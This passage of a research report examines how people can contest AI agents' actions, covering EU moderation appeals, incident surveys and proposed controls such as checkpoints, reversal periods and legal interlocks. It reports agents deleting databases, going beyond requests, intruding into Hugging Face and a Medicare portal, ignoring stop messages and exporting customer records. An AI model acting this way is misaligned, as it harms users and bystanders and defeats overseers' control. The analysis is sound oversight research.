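The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies rights of this kind on a very large scale. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must generally send the user a statement of reasons that discloses whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified dispute body or to court.

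This removes several of the obstacles facing people affected by AI agents. The user receives notice, knows which company acted and has somewhere to send her objection. Larger platforms must also offer the procedure to every user, whether or not the case attracts publicity. However, the post usually stays down during the review, so if it concerns an election, winning the appeal after polling day may do her little good.

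Platforms record billions of moderation decisions a year in the European Commission's public database and mark those made by software alone. By the Commission's count in early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures cover decisions made by people as well as software.

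Nearly 50 million reversals are good evidence that people will use a right to contest when they receive notice and complaining is easy. The reversals also show that review changes outcomes, whereas the department ignored the Robodebt rulings when handling other people's cases.

The 30% covers only decisions that people chose to challenge, so it doesn't show how often the platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, users contest 20,000 and the platform reverses 6,000 of those, or 30%. If it was right in every other case, its error rate is 0.6%. If it was also wrong in a tenth of the 980,000 uncontested decisions, it made 104,000 errors, a rate of 10.4%.

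Reviewers can also be wrong, for example if an understaffed platform restores posts without checking them closely. The European Commission reports that outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most, so the 52% rate can't be applied to other complaints.

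Estimating the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested. The DSA requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but they largely measure it themselves. An operator could check an agent's actions by drawing a similar random sample from the agent's log instead of from complaints.

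## What three surveys of incidents and documents show

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of AI agents' actions and check it for errors. Their broadest evidence comes from reported incidents and published documents. It helps them judge whether individual cases are typical, which they can't tell from the cases alone. For example, PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but perhaps most agents fail slowly and that deletion became famous because it was fast.

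Wang and colleagues sorted hundreds of reported incidents into categories, as did Perez. Shi and DiFranzo sorted 63 public documents about agents by what the documents disclose.

### Two databases built from press reports

Wang and colleagues used the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, which both summarise publicly reported harms and link to the coverage. On 17 June 2026 they together held 3,754 records. The researchers searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. The researchers read the linked reports and dropped 255 candidates, about half of them because the system wasn't an agent by their definition, which left 695 incidents.

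The researchers checked 280 of the records they had set aside and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones.

Perez used only the AI Incident Database (May 2026 version) but tried to cover all of it. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories and excluded another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 go back to 2003.

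The two sets partly overlap, so they can't confirm each other as separate collections could. At most 309 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues kept came from the AI Incident Database, but both sets depend heavily on what journalists chose to cover.

At least eight of the cases already described are among the 695: the PocketOS, Replit and Antigravity deletions, the Meta director's emails, the Kiro interruption, the eggs, the post about Shambaugh and the gym waiting list. Comparing them with the other 687 gives some idea of how unusual they are. Neither study could include OpenAI's intrusions at Hugging Face and Services Australia. The agent entered the Medicare portal the day after Wang and colleagues copied the databases.

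### Whether anyone had time to step in

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include chatbots such as Replika and Bing Chat, so they divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a user took part in each of the system's actions. In 242 high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead, while the user only set the task, approved proposals or watched. The systems in this second group resemble the agents in the earlier cases.

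The researchers identified twelve kinds of failure, and a single incident could involve several. Five matter most for contesting an action. The percentages are shares of each autonomy group.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: the failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
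| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the system, or to pass control to a person, didn't work | 25 (5.5%) | 17 (7.0%) |
| No effective repair: the people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (8.3%) |
| Failure goes undetected: nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 114 (25.2%) | 38 (15.7%) |
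| Boundary violation: the system did more than the user had asked, or reached further than the user understood | 170 (37.5%) | 91 (37.6%) |

Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the differences between these counts, because the databases include only failures that became public. They do say that the figures for timely intervention fit their explanation that a more autonomous system does more between the times a person is involved.

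Their caution is clearly right for failed interventions and failed repairs. If autonomy made no difference, about 15 of the 42 incidents in each of those rows would be in the high-autonomy group. The actual numbers are 17 and 20, and a few extra news stories could explain the difference. For timely intervention, the expected number is about 21 of 60, but the actual number is 54. Only a strong bias in reporting could produce a gap that large. Some such bias is likely, because an agent that deletes a database in seconds makes a better news story than one that slowly corrupts it.

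The definitions also explain part of the gap. A user who takes part in everything a system does can usually step in, so few low-autonomy incidents could count as leaving no time to intervene. The exceptions include systems that publish straight to an audience, such as Apple's notification summaries, which told people that a player had won a darts championship before the final had begun.

Even at high autonomy, speed was only part of the problem. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The firm had no checkpoint between the request and the export, and its system logged the export only after the data had left. Requiring approval might have prevented the export, however fast the agent worked.

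On these figures, the PocketOS deletion is not typical. The researchers recorded a lack of time to intervene in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%). They more often found that the agent had gone beyond what the user asked, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. This was equally common in low-autonomy incidents, such as one in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

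Similar percentages can include very different kinds of failed intervention. At low autonomy, for example, Replika's chatbot kept making sexual advances after a user told it to stop. At high autonomy, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and the technicians it had already sent were still on the road after the staff succeeded.

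Failed repairs also differ in whether anything remains to be corrected. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the statements were removed but returned after three days. Microsoft could in principle have corrected Copilot's answers because the system was still producing them, whereas the user whose drive Antigravity erased had nothing comparable to correct.

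### Failures that nobody reported

In the row for undetected failures, only 16% of the high-autonomy incidents went unnoticed at first, compared with 25% of the low-autonomy incidents. This seems to contradict the worry that people affected by agents often don't find out.

But an incident can enter a database only after somebody has noticed it. Many of the low-autonomy cases are like the report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, in which an outside academic spotted invented references after publication. Readers can check references even years later, but a supplier whom an agent moves down a list has no document to check, and unless someone tells her, no news story or database entry will follow. We can therefore infer very little from the 16% about how often agents' errors go unnoticed.

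Press reports can also make damage look more permanent than it was. Wang and colleagues cite PocketOS's deleted backups as an example of an action that destroyed what was needed to reverse it, but Railway later restored the database. The researchers checked incidents against linked reports, which may not include later coverage of a recovery. Some of the 42 incidents without an effective repair may have had one eventually. Other permanent losses may be missing because nobody wrote about them.

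Two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents to test whether their categories were clear. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.91 for both timely intervention and failed interventions, 0.79 for failed repairs and 0.95 for autonomy. These are good scores, but both coders read the same news reports, so their agreement can't correct for what the reports left out.

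The researchers also warn that their incidents span 2016 to 2026, and that most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Comparing incidents by autonomy therefore partly means comparing older systems with newer ones. Their high-autonomy group also doesn't distinguish users who approved the agent's plan beforehand from those who only saw a summary afterwards. This matters for contesting because only the users who saw the plan had a chance to object before the agent acted.

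### Whether anything stopped the system

Perez asked what, if anything, stopped each system and what could have stopped it. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the same reports and answer separately. When the models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had set in advance.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later software fix or a lawsuit did not count as stopping it. The remaining borderline cases were counted as stopped, and counting them as not stopped would raise the 80% to about 86%.

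In the other 241 incidents, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a halt 58 times, courts did so 41 times, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut a system off 34 times. A technical cut-off inside the system worked only 32 times.

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez distinguished three explanations. Someone could have used an available stop and didn't, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require one, or the necessary technology didn't exist. He gives COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, as an example of missing authority. Switching it off would have been easy, and critics had documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges didn't halt it and nobody else did. His totals and percentages give this breakdown by autonomy:

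| System | Incidents | Stopped | Available stop not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended heavily on the type of harm. Authority was the missing element in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of harm to society and 83% of cases involving information, such as deepfakes and defamation. It was the missing element in only 20% of cases of physical harm, which usually lacked the technology instead.

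Perez concludes from 35 incidents that agentic systems mostly lack the technical means for people to stop them. Those means were missing in 30 of the incidents, but only six of those 30 involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. A car that can't recognise a lorry in time is a different engineering problem from an email agent that ignores a message telling it to stop.

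The conclusion also leaves out the largest group of agentic incidents in which no one stopped the system, the 47 in which someone had a means to stop it and didn't use it. OpenAI similarly failed to act on early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. The count of 47 may be too high. The two language models often differed on whether a stop was available or merely possible, such as when an operator could switch off its own system but had no duty to do so. Perez treated the stop as available when no other rule settled the case.

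These judgments are less reliable than those of Wang and colleagues. The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system (kappa 0.46), but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible (kappa 0.32). Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the judgment in five, so two models can make the same mistake.

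One of his rules also makes the finding that authority is usually missing more likely. The rule classifies harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, on the reasoning that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 incidents where authority was missing. Someone who thought the main problem was that deepfakes are hard to detect would classify many of those incidents as technical.

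### Why stops were more common at higher autonomy

Perez found that 32% of agentic systems were stopped, compared with 23% of systems that assist a person's decision and 18% of the rest. Wang and colleagues found that people were far more likely to be too late to intervene when a system had high autonomy. Both findings can be true because they describe different events.

Wang and colleagues asked whether a person could prevent a particular action from taking effect. Perez asked whether anything halted the system, and in 209 of the 241 cases a company, agency, court or infrastructure provider halted it. Wang and colleagues list the incident with the Meta director's emails as a failed intervention, because her messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. The same incident would presumably count as a stop by Perez's question, because she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

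A stop can also come years too late for most of the people affected. Perez lists Robodebt among the systems that a court stopped, but the court made its order more than four years after the scheme began.

It isn't always clear what he counts as a stop. His rules exclude withdrawing a system once the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a small child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. The suspension may have protected other pedestrians.

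The types of system differ too. The 120 agentic incidents include ones with cars and robots, and 81 involved physical harm, whereas Wang and colleagues studied mainly software. A self-driving car often needs a permit that a regulator can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021, but an agent that manages someone's email doesn't need one. Perez adjusted for the type of harm and still found that the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. But he didn't adjust for whether the system was a vehicle or software, so his figures don't show whether software agents are easier to stop than chatbots.

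Most incidents in the database involve information, such as deepfakes and false claims, and copies can keep circulating whatever happens to the system that made them. These cases probably lower the overall stop rate, which would help explain why the rate for agentic systems is relatively high.

Perez says his evidence can't explain the pattern. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous. He also warns that the models were less reliable at judging autonomy than at judging what stopped a system, although he reviewed the disputed classifications himself. Even if the pattern is real, 82 of the 120 agentic incidents ended without the system being stopped.

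### What documents say about undoing an action

When a company quickly undoes its agent's mistakes, they may never make the news, so incident databases can miss the controls that worked. Public documents might still describe those controls. Shi and DiFranzo looked for them in 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

They judged whether each document clearly described a function, described it partly, left it unclear or showed that it was absent. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, because a second attempt doesn't undo the effects of the first. A feedback form didn't fully count as a way to contest an action unless the document also described how someone would review the complaint.

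| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The rows for checkpoints and recovery add up to 62 because each function didn't apply to one document.

The only clear case of contestability is the general framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues, which isn't about an agent. None of the documents describing an actual agent clearly explained how someone could challenge its actions and get a review.

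The 37-to-1 gap between traces and contestability depends on how much a partial description counts. If partial descriptions count in full, 60 documents cover traces, 40 cover recovery and 29 cover contestability. The order stays the same, but the gap narrows to about two to one. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when the review happened or which effects the rollback could undo. A promise of rollback that doesn't mention the 30-day limit would be of little use to the roofer whose photographs an agent deleted.

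Research papers also have a reason to leave such things out. A paper that tests whether an agent can use an airline's booking system needs to record what the agent did, but it has no customers who might complain. The 17 other sources are therefore more relevant. Nine of them clearly described traces, none clearly described recovery, and one (the general framework) clearly described contestability. This is the same pattern, but 17 documents are too few to conclude much more.

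Shi and DiFranzo deliberately favoured documents with enough detail to examine, so their counts can't be generalised to all agents. They report no independent check of the main coding, which one person did. Because so many documents were coded as partial or unclear, a stricter or more generous coder could have produced noticeably different counts. Shi and DiFranzo also searched the texts for relevant words and found terms about tools and traces far more often than terms about checkpoints, rollback or appeals. This supports the direction of their result, but a document can mention rollback without offering a usable form of it.

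They don't claim the controls are missing from real products. A survey of public documents could easily have missed Railway's disaster backups, for example. However, a control does more good if people know about it.

### Where the findings agree

All three studies suggest that people can learn what an AI system did more easily than they can stop or undo it. Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control usually did so from outside the system. In one low-autonomy case, a man in Germany couldn't use his phone to silence an Alexa speaker playing music at 2 a.m., and police had to enter his flat to unplug it. Perez found that technical cut-offs accounted for only 13% of stops. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly placed checkpoint in just six documents.

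The agreement among the three studies carries somewhat more weight because Shi and DiFranzo relied on documents rather than the incident databases. Good controls could still be common but missed by all three studies. A checkpoint that stops a bad deletion produces no incident, and a company may not describe it publicly.

Wang and colleagues also agree with Shi and DiFranzo about people who never used the agent. In the high-autonomy incidents, the people harmed often had no way to interact with the system. Thirty of the 63 documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, yet almost none clearly gave those people a way to object. Perez didn't examine this because his questions were about stopping the system.

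None of the studies measured how long people took to notice an action, find the responsible party and get a decision, or how long the action could still be reversed. The incident databases couldn't have supplied those times. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database has a field for whether an outcome could be undone, who bore the consequences, or how many steps the agent took after the last human input.

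## Proposals for keeping agents' actions open to challenge

The man who lost his seat when his colleague's AI agent cancelled their shared booking needed notice, time to respond, and someone at the airline with the authority to help him. Suppose the agent cancelled the booking at 9 am on Monday, the flight leaves on Thursday, and the airline resold his seat at 3 pm that Monday. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several controls that might have changed the outcome, but few have any test results, and most would help the agent's operator more than they would help him.

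### Checkpoints before actions that nobody can undo

Shi and DiFranzo recommend deciding before deployment whether the effects of each kind of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. This classification determines what the operator should prepare, such as a saved copy of a file or a period for cancelling a transaction. If recovery is impossible, they recommend documenting that and adding a stricter checkpoint before the action.

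The seat cancellation changes class at 3 pm, because the airline can easily reverse it only until then. Someone writing the list months earlier can't know when a particular seat will sell, so the cautious choice is to require approval for every cancellation.

The agent would ask the woman who wanted the later flight, but she would probably say yes to a vague question such as "Shall I proceed?" Shi and DiFranzo want the request to show the exact itinerary, the price, the restrictions and every affected traveller. A warning such as "This will also cancel your colleague's seat" might well have prevented the cancellation. They also want permissions to specify people as well as resources, because access to a customer's account doesn't imply authority over everyone booked through it.

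He would still have relied on her to read it. The checkpoint gives him no notice, no extra time and nobody to complain to. The agent could ask him as well, but then one traveller who ignored his email could stop a whole group from changing flights.

*Designing for Doubt* tests a related control that blocks an agent's next step when the agent lacks information, can't confirm the current state or has no authority to make a binding commitment. The agent then asks for what is missing, runs one check or hands the task to someone else. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the control blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, with 75–92% usability on authorised tasks. These results are good evidence that software can make agents pause, but they don't show that the people the agents ask will decide well.

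Developers may also have little incentive to add pauses. *Designing for Doubt* cites research on web-agent tests that give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

### Full speed within limits set beforehand

An operator could avoid most approval requests by letting an agent act freely wherever someone can undo the result within a tolerable time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about software security, calls its version of this idea bounded autonomy. Under bounded autonomy, how much a system may do alone depends on how serious and reversible the consequences are, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to attackers. People still set the requirements and can halt everything as a last resort.

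For the booking, the limit might allow an agent to cancel a seat only if the airline holds it for 24 hours. The man could then get it back until 9 am on Tuesday, however fast the agent had acted. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way, and stock exchanges use trading pauses for a similar purpose.

Holding seats costs money, though. Suppose agents cancel 200 seats a day and two of those cancellations are mistakes. If the airline holds every seat and loses a $300 sale on 5% of them, it loses $3,000 a day, or $1,500 for each mistake it can reverse. If it holds only the 20 seats from bookings with several travellers, and both mistakes are among them, it loses $300 a day, or $150 for each mistake. A narrow limit can therefore be much cheaper than a general one, provided the airline knows where the mistakes occur.

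The main weakness is that the operator usually decides how much delay is tolerable. Restoring a database on Sunday may seem fast enough to a hosting company but not to someone at a car rental counter on Saturday. Limits on single actions can also fail to prevent the harm from many small ones, as happened with Knight Capital's trades.

This proposal gives the man more time, but all 24 hours could pass before he learns that they have started. He also still needs someone at the airline to approve the reversal.

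### Legal conditions that software checks before each action

In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, people write legal conditions in advance and software applies them at the agent's speed. An organisation registers its agent to a legally responsible person or company. Lawyers pair the ordinary wording of a contract with code where they can express a term as a rule. A component called the legal interlock then compares each proposed action with the conditions and returns one of four verdicts:

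| Verdict | When it applies | Example with the shared booking |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The conditions permit the action | Both travellers have recorded their consent |
| Deny | The conditions forbid it | The man has not agreed to give up his seat |
| Escalate | The conditions don't settle the matter, or they call for a person | The booking says only that "the group" may change flights |
| Forward | Another designated system must decide | The contract sends changes to group bookings to a system that both companies accept |

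Some terms need interpretation, such as a ban on misleading customers. The parties can designate an AI system to assess these terms, and can have the interlock escalate doubtful cases. A separate machine-learning component may learn from people's past decisions, but it can only add restrictions or ask for approval, and can't turn a "deny" into an "allow".

The parties can also agree that certain actions need an "allow" from several separately run interlocks. An airline could use this to stop an employer's agent from changing a group booking on the employer's authority alone.

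The interlock enforces only the conditions its drafters thought to include, so it would allow the cancellation if none of them covered fellow travellers. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online shop, keeps to its spending limit and sells only to approved customers, but misleads them about prices. They accept that poor drafting can do more harm than good.

The drafters also work for the contracting parties. Blycha and colleagues concede that someone outside the contract must rely on the general law for a remedy, if it offers one. The man has his own ticket contract with the airline, which may help, but none of the four verdicts guarantees him notice. An escalation would delay the cancellation and give him a little time. But the escalation goes to the person responsible for the agent, and the design does not require that person to hear his side.

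Blycha and colleagues have simulations running on a supercomputer but no published results, and they describe their strongest claims of prevention as design claims. The nearest evidence they cite comes from Flinders University in Australia, where researchers placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four AI models. All four models performed better with the layer, across about 12,600 scored responses. But that system answered questions for government users, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations. Checking the sources in an answer is probably easier than judging whether a cancellation is lawful.

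### Notice and a complaint route for people who never used the agent

Shi and DiFranzo's remaining proposal uses their identifier for each action. An affected person would quote it to a public contact point, which would use it to find the record. They would then see what the agent did to them, on whose claimed authority, which organisation is responsible and what remedy they can seek.

Notice and a reversal period are much more useful together than either is alone. At 9.05 am, the airline might email him to say that software acting for another passenger had cancelled his seat, with a reference number and a link for objecting. If he reads the email at 1 pm, objects ten minutes later and gets a decision at 5 pm, the process takes about eight hours. That is too slow if the airline resells the seat at 3 pm, but easily fast enough if it holds the seat for 24 hours.

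Only this proposal offers him both notice and someone to decide. The notice might not reach him if the booking lists a single contact address, which probably belongs to whoever made the booking. The email would then go to the woman's inbox, where her agent might file it before anyone read it. Airlines could collect an address for each traveller, but a website that an agent posts on may have no way to contact the person the post describes.

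Shi and DiFranzo also want organisations to keep evidence long enough for people to discover the effect, and to preserve it for longer once a dispute begins. They haven't tested any of this with affected people. They suggest interviews and audits of complaints to find out whether people can connect a complaint to the action that harmed them, since having a complaint form doesn't show that they can. Appeals against content moderation in the EU suggest that people use a complaint process when they are notified, although platforms already know how to reach the users whose posts they remove.

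### Approval requests that people stop reading

Checkpoints and escalations both depend on someone reading the requests they generate. The results in *Designing for Doubt* help show how hard that could become. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them are hazardous, and any shortfall from 100% usability consists of harmless actions being paused. Software with the reported accuracy would stop about 90 hazardous actions and roughly 800 to 2,500 harmless ones. Only 3–10% of the requests reaching a reviewer would concern a real hazard, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 90–97% of the time. Rates from 144 test scenarios may not hold in a real business, but any control that looks for rare events has this problem.

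*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) cites a 2010 review which found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated outputs and scrutinise them less than their own judgment. The article is about hiring software, where a reviewer may see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it.

Blycha and colleagues would let operators cap the number of escalations. If an agent exceeded the cap, the system would narrow its permissions or bring in a second approver. The system would also record each approval under a named person. The cap is sensible because it slows the agent down when people can't keep up. Recording a name is less reassuring because, as Montgomery points out, a record of approval doesn't show whether refusing was a practical option. Montgomery uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for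 a person who takes the blame for a system they don't control. An airline clerk with ten seconds to review each request would be in that position.

Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. Shi and DiFranzo suggest grouping low-risk actions and interrupting only before the first consequential change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so a reviewer could see the effect on both travellers before the agent's recommendation. An operator could also include some requests it knows are wrong and count how many are approved. Shi and DiFranzo list approval quality and consent fatigue among what experiments still need to measure, so these remedies are reasonable guesses for now.

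### When waiting does harm

Waiting for human approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting without it. For example, an intruder can copy data while a defensive agent waits for permission to disconnect a server. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real code, with no human help allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this result as a reason to let such systems run unsupervised in some settings. But finding flaws rarely hurts a bystander, while cutting someone off from an account or a flight often does.

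Suppose the airline's own fraud agent suspects that someone bought the man's ticket with a stolen card. Acting before a person reviews the case is worthwhile if

*p × L > (1 − p) × H,*

where *p* is the chance that the suspicion is right, *L* is the loss from waiting and *H* is the harm to an innocent customer. Say *p* is 30% and waiting for a review would cost the airline $600 if the suspicion is right, so the left side is $180. Suspending the ticket on Monday might cause an innocent man $50 of trouble, which makes the right side $35, and the agent should act. Cancelling the ticket and reselling the seat might cost him $900. The right side is then $630, and the agent should wait.

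The agent can act quickly if it chooses a temporary measure. But an hour before departure, a suspension would do nearly as much harm as a cancellation, so the agent has more reason to wait unless a reviewer can answer within minutes.

The airline must also decide what happens if no reviewer answers. If the suspension lapses, a thief may only have to wait. If it continues, a temporary suspension can become permanent at an understaffed airline without anyone deciding that it should. A later remedy such as a refund does little for someone who has missed a funeral, so a ticket suspension should probably lapse unless a person renews it. But an intruder's access to a server should probably stay blocked, because wrongly restoring it could expose thousands of people.

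### Private logs and dishonest objections

A reviewer needs evidence, but a full log of the woman's agent might include her emails, calendar and card details. Shi and DiFranzo warn that such logs can become surveillance, particularly of employees. They propose different views of the same record, so the man sees only the action involving him while an auditor sees the permissions and policies behind it.

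Under AULA, the standard record contains a digest of what the agent sent or received. A digest is a short code computed from the data that can later show whether someone has altered a copy. The parties can also agree to keep an encrypted recording and open it only on set terms, much as investigators do with cockpit recordings. This protects privacy but limits oversight. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that when the parties encrypt everything between themselves, the system can't detect harmful patterns that appear only in the content. A digest also can't help the man if the operator has deleted the original.

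Someone might object dishonestly, for example to block a rival's purchase or keep a seat off sale. Requiring extensive proof before accepting any objection would deter this, but honest people could struggle to provide it, as Robodebt recipients did with old payslips. It seems better to require more proof the more an objection would burden others. For example, anyone who quotes a valid identifier could have the log preserved, since storage is cheap, but only someone named on the booking could have the seat held, and only once.

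A named passenger could still lie about whether he had agreed to the cancellation. The reviewer would have to compare his account with the woman's, and the airline might sometimes restore a seat to someone who had changed his mind. If the hold is short, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit to passengers who tell the truth.

### Agents that object on people's behalf

If agents act too fast for people to follow, affected people could use agents of their own. The man's agent could check his bookings every few minutes, notice the cancellation at 9.05 am, find the airline's contact point and object within minutes. He would not have to understand the airline's procedures or spend an afternoon dealing with them.

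Personal agents could reduce an imbalance of power in disputes. Diakopoulos notes that contesting a decision is expensive and that groups can bring more information and resources than individuals can. He mentions designs that help people find others in the same position, which personal agents might do at scale with their users' permission. If such agents had existed during Robodebt, they could have compared debt notices and found the same averaging error in thousands of them, even while the tribunal's rulings stayed private.

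Filing objections faster doesn't speed up the decisions on them, however. Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day and it can review 150 objections a day. If personal agents raised the share of contested actions from 2% to 10%, the operator's backlog would grow by 850 cases a day instead of 50. Operators would then have a strong reason to let AI systems decide the objections too.

*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article by Zoe McCallum, who argues that an AI judge would know the law thoroughly, would not vary with the time of day and would be less biased than people. Consistency would matter to passengers who now get different answers from different clerks. Downes replies that people sense countless details they can't name or offer as an explanation. That is a weak defence of human reviewers, because the losing side can't challenge a reason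 nobody can state.

Diakopoulos makes a better objection, that AI systems can't and shouldn't settle arguments over facts and norms. Software could check whether the man had recorded his consent, but whether the person who makes a booking *should* be able to cancel everyone else's seat depends on what passengers owe one another and what the airline owes them. "Can't" may be too strong, since an AI system can produce a competent argument on either side. The claim that AI systems shouldn't settle such arguments is harder to dismiss. Diakopoulos stresses that a forum needs the power to compel explanations and settle the dispute, and an AI referee that the airline chose and configured would leave that power with the airline.

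Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI to automate such judgments about claims in the media, but the site later went offline, according to *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026). A site can close for many reasons, so this is little evidence about whether AI can judge disputes well.

Shared errors are a more measurable concern. The airline's agent, the man's agent and an AI reviewer might all run on similar models and overlook the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio for detecting this:

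*ρ = share of the first system's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses.*

A ρ of 1 means that the two systems fail independently. Suppose the airline's agents wrongly cancel 200 seats a month, and passengers' agents miss 10% of planted errors. The passengers' agents would miss 20 of the cancellations if ρ is 1, but 80 if ρ is 4, and the airline may take the lack of challenges as agreement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research suggesting that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve, but its wider hypothesis about systems that build, defend and test software is untested.

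Personal agents seem most useful for noticing actions, gathering evidence and filing objections. An airline could also shorten the queue by letting software grant simple objections, such as a request to return a seat that is still empty, and leave refusals to a person. If the airline had already resold the seat, a person would have to decide, because giving it back would take it from another passenger who had done nothing wrong.

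## Whether lost contestability is a separate category of risk

Holding seats and paying people to review objections cost money, and an airline might reasonably ask whether it needs to do either once its AI agents stop making mistakes. Better security and better-tested agents should shrink the problem if people lose the ability to contest agents' actions only as a side effect of misuse and robustness failure. But if lost contestability is a separate risk, an operator could get both right and still leave people with no way to challenge what its agents do to them.

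One test of whether lost contestability is a separate category of risk is to assume that the operator means no harm and the system does what it was built to do, then ask whether any harm remains that a timely challenge would have prevented or limited.

### Applying the test

Most of the earlier cases involve agents that visibly went wrong. An exception in the collection by Wang and colleagues is a shopping trial in which Amazon created listings for independent retailers' products by copying information from the retailers' public websites without their knowledge. Some listings had AI-generated images in place of the retailer's photographs, or prices and stock that didn't match the retailer's site.

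| Case | Immediate cause | Was a challenge possible in time? | What a timely challenge would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Robustness failure | For PocketOS, yes, though Railway took two days to act; for the rental firms, no | Saturday's bookings might have survived |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Unintended behaviour in a test, closest to robustness failure | Not with OpenAI, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were | OpenAI might have halted the test runs sooner |
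| Medicare portal | Unintended behaviour in a test, closest to robustness failure | No, because Services Australia didn't know | An earlier repair, though nobody could undo the reading of the files |
| Post about Scott Shambaugh | Misuse if the operator ordered it, otherwise closer to robustness failure | He objected at once, but nobody answered for six days | Early readers might have seen a correction |
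| Gym waiting list | Robustness failure | No, because apparently nobody told the member | The gym could perhaps have restored the place before the class |
| Eggs bought by Operator | Robustness failure | Probably, until someone picked up the eggs | Instacart might have cancelled the order |
| Knight Capital | Robustness failure after an installation error | Yes, but the rules left most trades standing | Smaller losses for Knight, at the expense of the firms it traded with |
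| Flash crash | Other: an automated sale followed its instructions in a nervous market | Only for trades at the most extreme prices | More sellers would have got their shares back, at the buyers' expense |
| Robodebt | Other: the software applied an unlawful rule as designed | For individual debts, yes, though collection could start first | Applying the March 2017 ruling to everyone could have spared people billed later |
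| Amazon's retail listings | Other: Amazon made listings without asking | Not before publication | Retailers could have refused or corrected the listings |

In seven of the ten cases, a better-behaved system or a better-intentioned operator would have left nothing to contest. The flash crash, Robodebt and Amazon's listings are harder to explain that way. Of these, the flash crash is much weaker evidence of a separate risk than Robodebt, because cancelling more trades would mostly have moved losses from one group of investors to another. Robodebt's software would have billed people wrongly even with no bugs, but it wasn't an AI agent. Amazon's listings did involve an agent. The wrong prices were errors, but even an accurate listing would have lacked the retailer's consent.

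An agent that works as intended but quietly treats someone unfairly is unlikely to make the news, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how often lost contestability is explained by some other fault.

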